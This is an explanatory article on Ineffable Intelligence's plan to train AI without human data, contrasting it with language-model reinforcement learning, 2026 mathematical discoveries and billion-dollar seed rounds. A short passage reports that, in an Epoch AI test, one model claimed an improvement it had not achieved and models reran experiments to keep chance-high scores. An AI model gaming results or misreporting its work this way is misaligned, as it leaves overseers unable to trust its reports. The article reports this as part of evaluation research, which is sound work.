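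DeepMind returned to human data in 2019 with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. The game is harder for an AI to learn than Go because players can't see the whole map, they choose from a vast number of possible actions at every moment, and a decision in the first minute may matter only in the fifteenth. The team first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. It then trained a league of agents against one another and gave them extra reward for following strategies that human players had used. The final version placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. In the team's tests, agents that trained without human data were far weaker, largely because random play in StarCraft almost never produces a sensible strategy.

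AlphaProof, the mathematics system of 2024, depended on people in more ways. It started from a language model pre-trained on text and code. Silver and Sutton write that it saw about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. A formal proof is one in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. The problems it practised on also had human origins, because another language model had translated around a million of them into formal statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and took up to three days over some of them. (The silver-medal score that DeepMind announced also counted a geometry problem that another system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved.)

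Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof to show that an AI system can generate a thousand times more data through experience than it received from humans. That accurately describes AlphaProof's training, but it is awkward evidence for Ineffable's plan because the reinforcement learning built on pre-training, which the company intends to skip.

A 2025 Nature paper by Junhyuk Oh, Silver and others supports the company's case more strongly. For decades, researchers have designed by hand the rules an agent uses to improve its policy from experience. Oh and his colleagues had a computer find such a rule. They let many agents learn in many different games, used a second neural network to determine how each agent updated itself, and adjusted that network so that the agents earned more reward. The rule found on the Atari games beat the best human-designed rules on those games, including MuZero's, and also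 did well on games that had not been used to find it. The results improved when the researchers added more, and more varied, environments. Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, and a company that builds many simulated worlds would have the environments this method needs. However, nearly all the tests were still games that display a score.

Over Silver's career, he and his colleagues stopped using human data for games with exact rules and a clear winner, but used it again when they moved on to messier problems. He could fairly reply that AlphaGo also needed human games but its successor did not, and that systems for StarCraft and mathematics may also stop needing human data, though nobody has yet shown that they will.

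### From Go to a simulated world

Silver and Sutton explain why reinforcement learning went out of fashion. Its great successes took place in simulators with a clear reward, and the agents "did not leap the gap" to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are ill-defined. Language models overtook it because human text covers almost everything. In their essay, Silver and Sutton propose letting agents learn from the real world, but the plans Silver has made public for Ineffable involve putting them in simulations.

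Silver has said little about the environments in which the agents would learn. He told WIRED that agents would learn there to achieve goals and collaborate with one another, but the interviewer found him "cagey" about the rest. NVIDIA adds that the system will train on rich forms of experience "quite distinct from human language" and may need new kinds of network. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence*, a short profile on the investor's website, mentions "engineering environments", which could mean simulated physics, software or machinery. The company has been much clearer about its goals than its methods. *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), a press release from Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence, lists language, science, mathematics and technology among the things the superlearner should rediscover and then surpass.

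Simulation is practical because an AI can have unlimited experience to learn from only if that experience is quick and easy to generate, and in the physical world it mostly isn't. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second. If each game had instead been an hour-long laboratory experiment, run one at a time, the same amount of experience would have taken about 560 years.

But unlike a simulation of Go, which reproduces the game exactly, a simulation of the world leaves almost everything out. Sutton, Silver's co-author and former supervisor, is a sharp critic of relying on artificial worlds. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview about his new company, Oak Lab, he said that the world is infinitely complex and "any simulation of it is microscopic". He was arguing against synthetic data, which other laboratories generate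 to supplement human text, but his examples also apply to simulated worlds. No simulator captures all the friction and wear in a robot's motors, let alone what goes on in another person's mind.

Huang, whose firm has invested in Ineffable, objected that some self-driving car companies have had good results training mainly in simulation and then adjusting their systems for real roads. Khurram Javed, Sutton's cofounder, replied by asking how many engineers that had taken. People build the simulator, then repeatedly find where it differs from reality and correct it. Javed proposes that agents instead learn from "simulators they make themselves", as MuZero did, and correct them from their own experience, which must still include experience of the real environment.

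His reply exposes a problem with the phrase "without human data". Engineers who write a simulator put what they know into it. If they program Newton's laws, an agent may rediscover them but cannot find out where they fail, because they never fail in the simulator. Silver's flat-earth example applies to simulators too, since engineers who believed the earth was flat would simulate a flat one, and an agent could explore it forever without learning otherwise.

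The objection is much weaker in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a proof checker is exact, and a theorem that follows from known axioms can still be completely new. The same is true of software and, to a large extent, of engineering, where a better turbine is a discovery even if the physics is a century old. The company may also hope that an agent that has learned to investigate thousands of different simulated universes would quickly learn to investigate ours. It would develop its skill in simulation, then use it to learn facts from the real world. This seems the most promising version of the plan, though Silver has not publicly committed to it.

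Choosing the reward may be even harder, because a world built to teach everything lacks the ready-made reward that Go has. In a 2021 paper, Silver, Sutton and two other researchers proposed that a single simple reward could be enough if the environment is rich enough. An animal that only needs to find food, for example, may have to learn to see, move, remember and cooperate. The idea is attractive, but it depends heavily on the environment, since the same reward teaches very little in a dull world. More specific rewards have their own problems. An agent rewarded for its pupils' exam results in Spanish may learn to drill them for the exam. And if the designers reward each step towards science, they have to know the steps, which again brings in human knowledge.

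Another difficulty is exploration, which means finding something worth rewarding in the first place. Even when two Go players move at random, the game ends and one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero received useful information from its first game. In few other problems is a reward so easy to reach. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after 20 correct actions in a row, with ten choices each time. A random attempt succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ tries, so even 29 million attempts, the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's longer run, would almost certainly all fail. An agent that has read human text starts with a fair idea of which actions are sensible. One that has read nothing must learn this through curiosity, easier tasks that lead up to harder ones, or competition with other agents. Ineffable has hired experts in such competition, but it teaches agents what they need to beat each other, and it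 is not obvious why that would include knowledge of a subject like chemistry.

Sriramagiri and colleagues, writing for the investor EQT Ventures, answer such doubts by pointing to evolution, which produced minds capable of mathematics without any intelligence to imitate. They are right that this can happen, but evolution took billions of years in an environment the size of a planet. Ineffable has $1.1 billion and, if Silver's timetable holds, about three years, so it has to find a far more efficient method.

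## The case for building on language models instead

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, argues that pre-training is a rough substitute for evolution, which has already shaped animals' brains by the time they are born. "We are not going to re-run evolution", he wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts*, an October 2025 essay that MarketNews reposted, but researchers have a huge number of documents from the internet. He calls pre-training "our crappy evolution" and says it gets a model far enough for reinforcement learning to take over.

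Most of the industry builds on language models. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, many people at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at Silver's old laboratory, still believe that language models have a lot of potential. They can agree with Silver that imitation has limits and that a system must eventually learn from its own attempts, and still think it foolish to start without everything people have already written.

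### What a head start is worth

The simplest argument is that imitation saves computation. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, the machine learning researcher Andrew Trask grants Sutton's point that babies and animals don't learn by predicting text, but says that Sutton overlooks how large this saving is. A system that discards what humanity and nature have already learned has to use computation to learn it all again.

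Learning from text first can vastly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to find a reward. The agent described earlier, which needs 20 correct actions in a row, succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts if it acts at random. If it has read enough to pick the right action half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and at 80 per cent about once in 87. An agent with mediocre judgement can therefore begin to learn from a reward that an agent acting at random would almost never find.

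In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a version of this argument to Sutton, Silver's co-author. He suggested that imitation gives a model a good "prior", a set of reasonable first guesses. The model then gets some answers right, and developers can train it on that experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is a first guess about the truth, and that a model that only predicts what people say has no truth to guess at because nothing that happens afterwards makes its words right or wrong. This is a fair objection to pre-training alone, but it is much weaker once reinforcement learning begins, because a reward then determines which answers are right and the model's guesses are much better than chance.

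In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepted several of Sutton's criticisms, including that language models can't keep learning once they are in use, but he thought imitation and reinforcement learning were continuous with each other. He also compared human data to fossil fuel, six months before Silver did so in WIRED. Patel saw fossil fuels as a necessary stage on the way to something better. The same point could be made in reply to Silver, since the first solar panels had to be made with energy from other sources.

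Karpathy has also questioned how much AlphaZero proves, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules, according to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025). But he agrees with Sutton that today's leading models lack a single clean algorithm that developers could let loose on the world, and he thinks the field may be exploring too little.

In June 2026, shyamal (2026), a user of the social network X, replied to Silver more directly. Silver's approach assumes that the reward fully specifies the task, shyamal wrote, and in most of the economy it doesn't. Winning fully defines success at Go, but no such definition exists for a good legal brief or a kind letter, and most of what a machine could learn about either comes from people. For such work, the useful question is how little human data a system can manage with. Silver and Sutton's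 essay comes close to this position, though Ineffable's plan doesn't.

### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Developers usually call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests.

The model first writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because it picks each word partly at random. A checking program then scores each answer, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a common version, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the training procedure compares each score with the rest of the group:

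A = (r − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Here r is the answer's score and A is its "advantage". If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantages. It limits the size of each change so that one lucky answer can't distort the model, then moves on to the next problem.

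If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will get at least one right answer in about 8 per cent of groups, so learning is slow but workable. A network with random parameters would write gibberish and might never get an answer right. This is why Patel's argument about first guesses matters in practice.

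DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. The company applied this kind of reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's success rate on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. It also began to write much longer answers and go back over its own steps, which nobody had taught it to do at that stage.

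Most of this resembles Silver's work on AlphaGo Zero, which also learned from its own attempts. The rules of Go determined which attempts succeeded, as the checking program does here. The main difference is that this approach starts with a language model already trained on human text, while AlphaGo Zero started from random play.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, shows how far a pre-trained model can go towards Silver's position. People usually supply the problems for this kind of training, but Zhao and colleagues had one model invent its own programming puzzles and then solve them. The model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that matched a set of examples. A computer checked the answers by running the programs. The researchers supplied only one trivial program to start with, which returns its input unchanged.

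The model earned one reward for solving puzzles and another for setting good ones. The reward for setting a puzzle was zero if the model always or never solved it. Otherwise, it was 1 minus the success rate, so a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75. This pushed the model towards puzzles at the edge of its ability, much as playing a copy of itself gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of the right strength.

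The 7-billion-parameter version specialised in code improved by about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on programming puzzles. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. But the "zero" in the title refers only to the second stage of training. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which had already been trained on about 18 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. They could already program before they began inventing puzzles, so the results don't show how an untrained network would have performed.

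| | Language model with checkable rewards | Absolute Zero | Ineffable's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pre-trained on human text | Pre-trained on human text | No pre-training |
| Practice problems | Mostly from people | The model invents them | Simulated worlds |
| Source of reward | A checking program | A computer that runs the code | Not announced |
| Form of reasoning | Mostly human language | Human language and code | Not announced |

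### The mathematics of 2026

Silver says that discovering new knowledge needs a different method. In 2026, however, language models found a good deal of it, mostly in mathematics.

The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all the points where the extended function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a simple, well-understood set. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate.

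On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed it the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how they used two independent tools to compare the theorem with the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several separately written checkers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports his own check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

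Claude did much more than fill in details of the proof, according to Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the idea of combining two arguments that already worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, it proposed how long a key chain of constructions had to be, a suggestion he expects to astonish other mathematicians. In July, forecasters had expected a proof some time in the 2040s, and a week before the result their estimate was still 2035.

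This is very strong evidence against the idea that a system that starts from human text can only repeat what people know, and it also suggests that the text was useful. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio describes the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a digest of the coverage, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A system without human data would have had to invent that number theory first or find a completely different route.

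Language models made some discoveries in 2026 without expert guidance. Silver's supporters can point out that an expert did guide Claude to this proof, over months of repeated work according to Quanta Magazine. But Torres also cites Quanta on 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude failed to prove it but found a new result about the zeros. Nobody had asked for that result, and mathematicians examined it only afterwards.

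Another discovery was a cryptographic attack that specialists had missed. Many codes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The most efficient systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, unreleased Claude models found the algorithm.

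The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets bigger. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential formula of 2ⁿ gives about 10³⁰¹ steps, while a typical quasi-polynomial formula, n raised to the power log₂ n, gives about 10³⁰. The actual formula here also includes huge constants. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who had the results two weeks early, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks against current American standards. Its importance is theoretical for now, though the group expects improvements. Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

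In both cases, a pre-trained language model was working in a field where a computer can check a proof, which is also where Silver's own method has the best chance. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, fits the pattern too, because the company wrote out its results in full in Lean (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". He means this as a warning, but it also describes where the two camps already agree.

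The proofs barely address Silver's flat-earth example. The number theory in Claude's training data was sound, and the new theorems follow from axioms that mathematicians already accepted. A model in a flat-earth world would have to discover that its training data was wrong, and deduction from accepted premises doesn't test whether it could.

### Evidence that the starting point still matters

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on Silver's side. It compares how well models solve problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation before and after reinforcement learning. Models usually get one attempt at each problem, but the researchers allowed up to 1,024 and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k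 is the number of attempts.

With one attempt at each problem, the models did better after reinforcement learning, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Given enough tries, the original models could already solve almost every problem that the trained models could.

A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. Before the training, a model solves the first problem in half its attempts and the second in one attempt out of a hundred. Afterwards, it solves the first 95 per cent of the time and the second never. The model has become more reliable, as its average score on a single attempt rises from 25.5 to 47.5 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, while the trained model would solve only the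 first.

If reinforcement learning only picks out answers that pre-training had already made possible, human data does limit what the models can do. The experiment is also awkward for Silver, because the method that failed to add anything was his own. Yue and colleagues found that training the models to imitate a stronger model did extend their range.

Other researchers soon challenged the measure. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 per cent chance of including it. Yue and colleagues had checked the reasoning by hand on some of the hardest problems, and guessing helps little with programming. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as correct only when both the answer and the reasoning were right. By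 that measure, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept their lead on the AIME problems however many attempts they had.

Another reply was to train for longer. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning on a small model for more than 2,000 steps, using logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. So the limit that Yue and colleagues found seems to be real for short training on familiar problems, but it is probably not a general law. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes a general law even less likely, although nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each stage of training contributed to Claude's ability.

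The research group Epoch AI tested something closer to experimental science. It asked two language models to invent a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments and no internet access.

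OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and correcting for time reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no improvement, although it reported one. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of the original result.

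This supports Silver more than the work on pass@k does, because the models could act, observe the results and try again, and still found nothing of value. The computer search by Oh, Silver and others did find a better learning rule, without a language model. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, since Oh's search worked on a small, well-defined part of the problem. Epoch AI also tested only one target method, on a budget of thousands of dollars, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

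The way the models failed should worry both camps. They reran nearly identical experiments and kept the scores that came out highest by chance. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An agent trained without any text could learn to do the same, because rerunning an experiment and keeping the best result raises the score whenever the reward is noisy.

### Ceiling or starting place

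Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that imitation is not enough and that reinforcement learning can go beyond what people know. They disagree about how human data affects a system that later learns from experience. Karpathy and Patel see it as a starting point that the system moves beyond. Silver and Sutton suspect that it leaves the system with habits and assumptions that more experience will not remove.

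Mathematics would be a good place to test this, because the reward is exact. Researchers could train three copies of the same network. The first would start with random parameters, the second would first be trained only on text written before 1900, and the third would first be trained on text up to the present. All three would then be trained to prove theorems, using the same checking program and the same total amount of computing, including any used to train on text. The researchers would plot how many new theorems each copy could prove as the amount of computing grew.

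Everyone would expect the first copy to start far behind. If human data limits how well a system can perform, the first copy should eventually overtake the others. If human data is only a starting point, the first copy might catch up, but there would be no reason to expect it to pull ahead. AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Master looks like an example of the first case, but Master's hand-designed features may explain some or all of that lead.

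A physics version would test the flat-earth example directly. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel considers whether a language model trained only on text up to 1900 could work out relativity. Researchers could put such a model in a simulator that follows Einstein's equations, let it measure light and fast particles, and see whether it gave up Newton's laws sooner or later than an agent that had never been taught them. They would have to keep later physics out of the training text, because even one modern footnote could reveal the answer. They would also need an untaught agent capable of doing physics, which nobody has built.

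Either experiment could be inconclusive. If the untaught copy never proved anything, its budget might just have been too small, and if the pre-trained copies led at one budget, the untaught copy might still overtake them at a larger one. Ineffable is in effect funding only the untaught copy. Without a pre-trained copy for comparison, even a good result would not show whether pre-training on some text would have produced it sooner.

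## How the round compares with other very large seed rounds

Ineffable's round was the largest seed round in Europe when the company announced it. That claim came from Ineffable, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) and Muvija M. Some reports wrongly called it the largest seed round in history. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had raised a $2 billion seed round at a valuation of $12 billion, according to McKay, in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*.

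Ineffable's $1.1 billion round broke a European seed record that had stood for less than seven weeks. In February, the data company PitchBook expected a $1 billion round for Ineffable to set the record easily, according to The Decoder, which compared the deal with the €105 million that the French company Mistral raised in 2023. But in March, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris company started by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, set the record first by raising $1.03 billion.

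Ineffable's round was about $70 million larger than AMI's, though $1.1 billion is a rounded figure and the true margin could be from about $20 million to $120 million. The "about $1 billion" Ineffable was reportedly seeking in February might not have exceeded AMI's total, so the extra $100 million it took by April probably made its round the larger one. Nothing suggests that the company enlarged the round to surpass AMI, and $100 million also pays for a lot of computing.

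As of early December 2026, Ineffable's seed round still seems to be the largest in Europe. Thinking Machines still holds the world record, but Ineffable has fallen from second place to third. On 2 December, Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist until August, announced a $1.2 billion seed round for Discovery Loop, a company that builds AI to automate research. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists Lightspeed and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the investors; both also backed Ineffable. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026) gives the same amount for the round.

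### The rounds side by side

An asterisk marks a figure that rests on press reports and is less certain than the rest.

| Date | Company | Based in | Amount | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | US | $2.0bn | $12bn | 16.7% |
| December 2026 | Discovery Loop | US | $1.2bn | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Ineffable Intelligence | UK | $1.1bn | $5.1bn | 21.6% |
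| March 2026 | AMI Labs | France | $1.03bn | $4.53bn* | 22.7% |
| September 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | US and Israel | $1.0bn | $5bn* | 20% |
| April 2026 | Recursive Superintelligence | Unconfirmed | $500m* | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| January 2026 | Humans& | US | $480m | $4.48bn* | 10.7% |
| June 2023 | Mistral | France | €105m | €240m* | 30–44% |

Reports put AMI's valuation at $3.5 billion before the new money, so the new investors' share is 1.03 ÷ 4.53. For Thinking Machines, the share is 2 ÷ 12, assuming that the $12 billion valuation included the $2 billion raised. If it did not, the share is 14.3 per cent. Mistral's row gives a wide range because it is also unclear whether its €240 million valuation included the new money.

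Discovery Loop has not disclosed its valuation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, cites an August report by Business Insider that the company was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. If that valuation held, the new investors own 11 or 12 per cent of the company.

*The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round* (Garfinkle, 2025) mentions Safe Superintelligence's $1 billion seed round and its reported $30 billion valuation in the same sentence, but the valuation came later. Dividing the round by that valuation would make the seed investors' share look six times too small.

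### An ordinary share at an extraordinary price

Ineffable's investors bought about the same share of the company as seed investors usually do. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) used records from Carta, which keeps share registers for start-ups, and found that the median software company sold 18 per cent of itself in its seed round. Ineffable and AMI sold slightly more, and Thinking Machines slightly less.

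In the first quarter of 2026, the median American seed round raised $3.0 million at a pre-money valuation of $18.4 million, according to *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey by PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association. Ineffable raised about 370 times as much, at about 220 times the valuation.

The round was expensive even by the standards of much older companies. Ineffable was five months old and had nothing to sell, but investors valued it at $4 billion before the new money. The median American company raising a Series D (usually the fourth round after the seed) or later that quarter was valued at about $2.4 billion before the new money and raised $190 million. Most companies at that stage have been selling something for years.

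The investors' normal-looking 21.6 per cent share of the company is not evidence that the price was reasonable, because the share would be the same if the investment and the valuation were both a hundred times smaller.

The companies' pre-money valuations were more alike than the amounts they raised, which ranged from $480 million to $1.1 billion. Ineffable and Humans& were each valued at $4.0 billion before the new money, and AMI at $3.5 billion. Safe Superintelligence was also valued at $4.0 billion if its reported $5 billion valuation included the new money. There seems to have been a going rate for a new laboratory run by well-known researchers.

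The Humans& round is evidence against the idea that Ineffable's valuation mainly reflected the size of its budget. Humans& needed less than half as much money, so its founders could have accepted a much lower valuation and still sold only a fifth of the company. Instead, they got nearly the same valuation as Silver and sold half as large a share. Four deals are too few to establish a going rate, though, and the later founders could have read about the earlier valuations and asked for the same. Thinking Machines was also valued far above the other companies, at $10 billion before the new investment.

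### Who decides what counts as a seed round

"Seed round" has no official definition. Carta's Walker (2023) wrote in *What Actually Counts as a Seed Round in Startup Fundraising* that "everyone had a different definition" before choosing his own. He set no maximum size but required at least $1 million, reasoning that few founders could raise that much from friends and family. If a round set a share price, it had to be the company's first to do so.

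PitchBook usually records a round as seed, whatever the amount, if the investors or the press release describe it that way. It classified Ineffable's round as seed because the company and its law firm both used the word.

National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Venture capital investment received by firms headquartered in the United States* (2026), a US government publication based on PitchBook's data, gives one set of rules for classifying rounds without a stage label. An unlabelled round counts as seed only if it is between $1 million and $10 million and the company has no earlier venture rounds and no venture capitalists on its board. Ineffable's round was 110 times the upper limit, so without the seed label it would have been classed under these rules as early-stage, the category for Series A and B.

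PitchBook-NVCA has a different rule for unlabelled deals. It counts a round as pre-seed if the company is under two years old and the round is its first investment from an institution. If Ineffable had not called its round a seed, it might have been counted as the largest pre-seed round in history. It might equally not have qualified as pre-seed, because Flying Fish had already invested.

Crunchbase, another widely used database, also uses a round's label when there is one. Its funding reports generally count a venture round of unknown stage as seed if it is $3 million or less and as late-stage if it is above $15 million. Dealroom, a European database, often sorts rounds in its charts by size alone, with seed at roughly $1–4 million and late-stage starting at $100 million. The same $1.1 billion round could therefore be classified as seed, pre-seed, early-stage or late-stage, depending on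 the database and on how the press release labels it.

Companies of similar size and age label their funding rounds differently. *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare* (Garfinkle, January 2026) lists a $480 million round that Humans& called a seed round and a $300 million round that Ricursive Intelligence (no relation to Recursive Superintelligence) called a Series A. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* records a $2 billion round for Reflection AI, another new laboratory. That round was the same size as the Thinking Machines round but does not appear in lists of seed rounds because it was a Series B.

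Reflection AI had raised money before, so it is fair not to call its round a seed round. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, is harder to classify. It reportedly started in 2025 with $6.2 billion, part of it from Bezos. Press reports generally did not call this a seed round. If the company had called it one, the record for a seed round would be about three times as large.

A stricter definition of a seed round could also change the European ranking. If a seed round had to be a company's first money from any professional investor, Flying Fish's investment would be Ineffable's seed round and the $1.1 billion would be its second round. AMI would then regain the record, provided no venture firm had backed it earlier. If seed rounds were limited to $10 million, none of the companies in the table would qualify.

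### Whether a billion-dollar seed is a contradiction in terms

Garfinkle compared the phrase "billion-dollar seed round" to oxymorons such as "jumbo shrimp" and "living dead". She also objected that a company that raises so much so early, before anybody knows whether its idea works, has to become enormous just to justify its first valuation.

Seed rounds were small so that investors could test ideas before funding them in full. Suppose it costs $3 million to test an idea and $1.1 billion to carry it out, and one idea in ten passes the test. An investor who tests ten ideas and then funds the one that passes spends $1.13 billion. An investor who fully funds all ten from the start spends $11 billion for the same one success. A billion-dollar seed round gives up this saving, and critics can fairly say that calling it a "seed round" wrongly suggests a cautious investment.

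PitchBook's *The Emergence of Pre-Seed* (2019) notes that seed deals had historically been relatively small. Garfinkle, using PitchBook's figures, puts the largest seed deal of 2015 at $50 million, for the company behind the drug Addyi. As of early 2025, the largest that year was $200 million, for Lila Sciences. Ineffable's round was more than five times that. Very large seed rounds predate the AI boom, however. Garfinkle also found that PitchBook's list included Quibi, a video streaming company that raised more than $1 billion before a disastrous launch.

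Using "seed" for such large rounds has also made some statistics nearly useless. European technology companies closed about 59 seed rounds in the first quarter of 2026, worth €1.4 billion, according to Tech.eu, or about €24 million each on average. AMI's round accounts for well over half the money, and the next largest was €40 million. Without AMI, the average falls to roughly €9 million, so the overall average would give most founders a badly distorted idea of what investors were offering.

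Rounds of $100 million or more took more than 40 per cent of the money in seed and Series A rounds, by Crunchbase's count, according to Garfinkle's 2026 article. Its headline misstates this as 40 per cent of the rounds. Rounds of $10 million or more made up only 9 per cent of seed deals, up from 2 per cent in 2018, in Crunchbase figures that CryptoRank reposted. The same figures include just 27 seed rounds above $100 million worldwide since the start of 2025. Pipeline Road's *AI Companies Dominate Largest Seed Rounds in Recent Months* (2026), also drawing on Crunchbase, counts at least 12 in the six months to March 2026.

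The argument for the label is that "seed" describes a company's stage, regardless of how much it raises. PitchBook's 2019 note supports this. PitchBook wrote that investors have used the term for decades for the earliest stages of venture investment, and that its definition had to change as the industry grew. Ineffable easily qualifies by stage, since it was raising money to find out whether its idea worked. Calling the round a Series A would have been more misleading, because it would have suggested that the company had already passed an earlier test.

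The term "seed" doesn't refer to a fixed amount, and seed rounds had been growing for years before anyone raised a billion dollars in one. The median pre-money seed valuation in PitchBook's 2019 note was $8.0 million, less than half the early 2026 figure. By 2019, investors had already begun to use "pre-seed" for the smaller rounds that used to be called seed.

The defenders are right that "seed" is accurate, because Ineffable had proved nothing yet. The critics are also right that people assume a seed round is a small bet, when these investors took a seed investor's risk at a higher valuation than most late-stage companies have. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo, treats Dean's round as a further sign of how far the definition has stretched in AI.

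The record for Europe's largest seed round deserves less attention than it got, because companies choose whether to call a round a seed and the title is good publicity. Among venture deals of every kind, $1.1 billion was not remarkable in 2026. PitchBook-NVCA counted four American deals above $15 billion in the first quarter alone, including $122 billion for OpenAI. Ineffable differed from OpenAI in how little it had to show investors when it asked for the money.

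## Why investors fund new AI labs, and why sceptics see a bubble

The press calls Ineffable and companies like it "neolabs". Kahn uses the word for frontier AI companies launched in the past two years, many by people who had left Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. His list also includes Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence, Sakana AI, Recursive Superintelligence, Core Automation and Adaption Labs. The word describes a company's age and ambition rather than its method, and some neolabs build the language models that Silver wants to do without.

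### What the neolabs are trying to build

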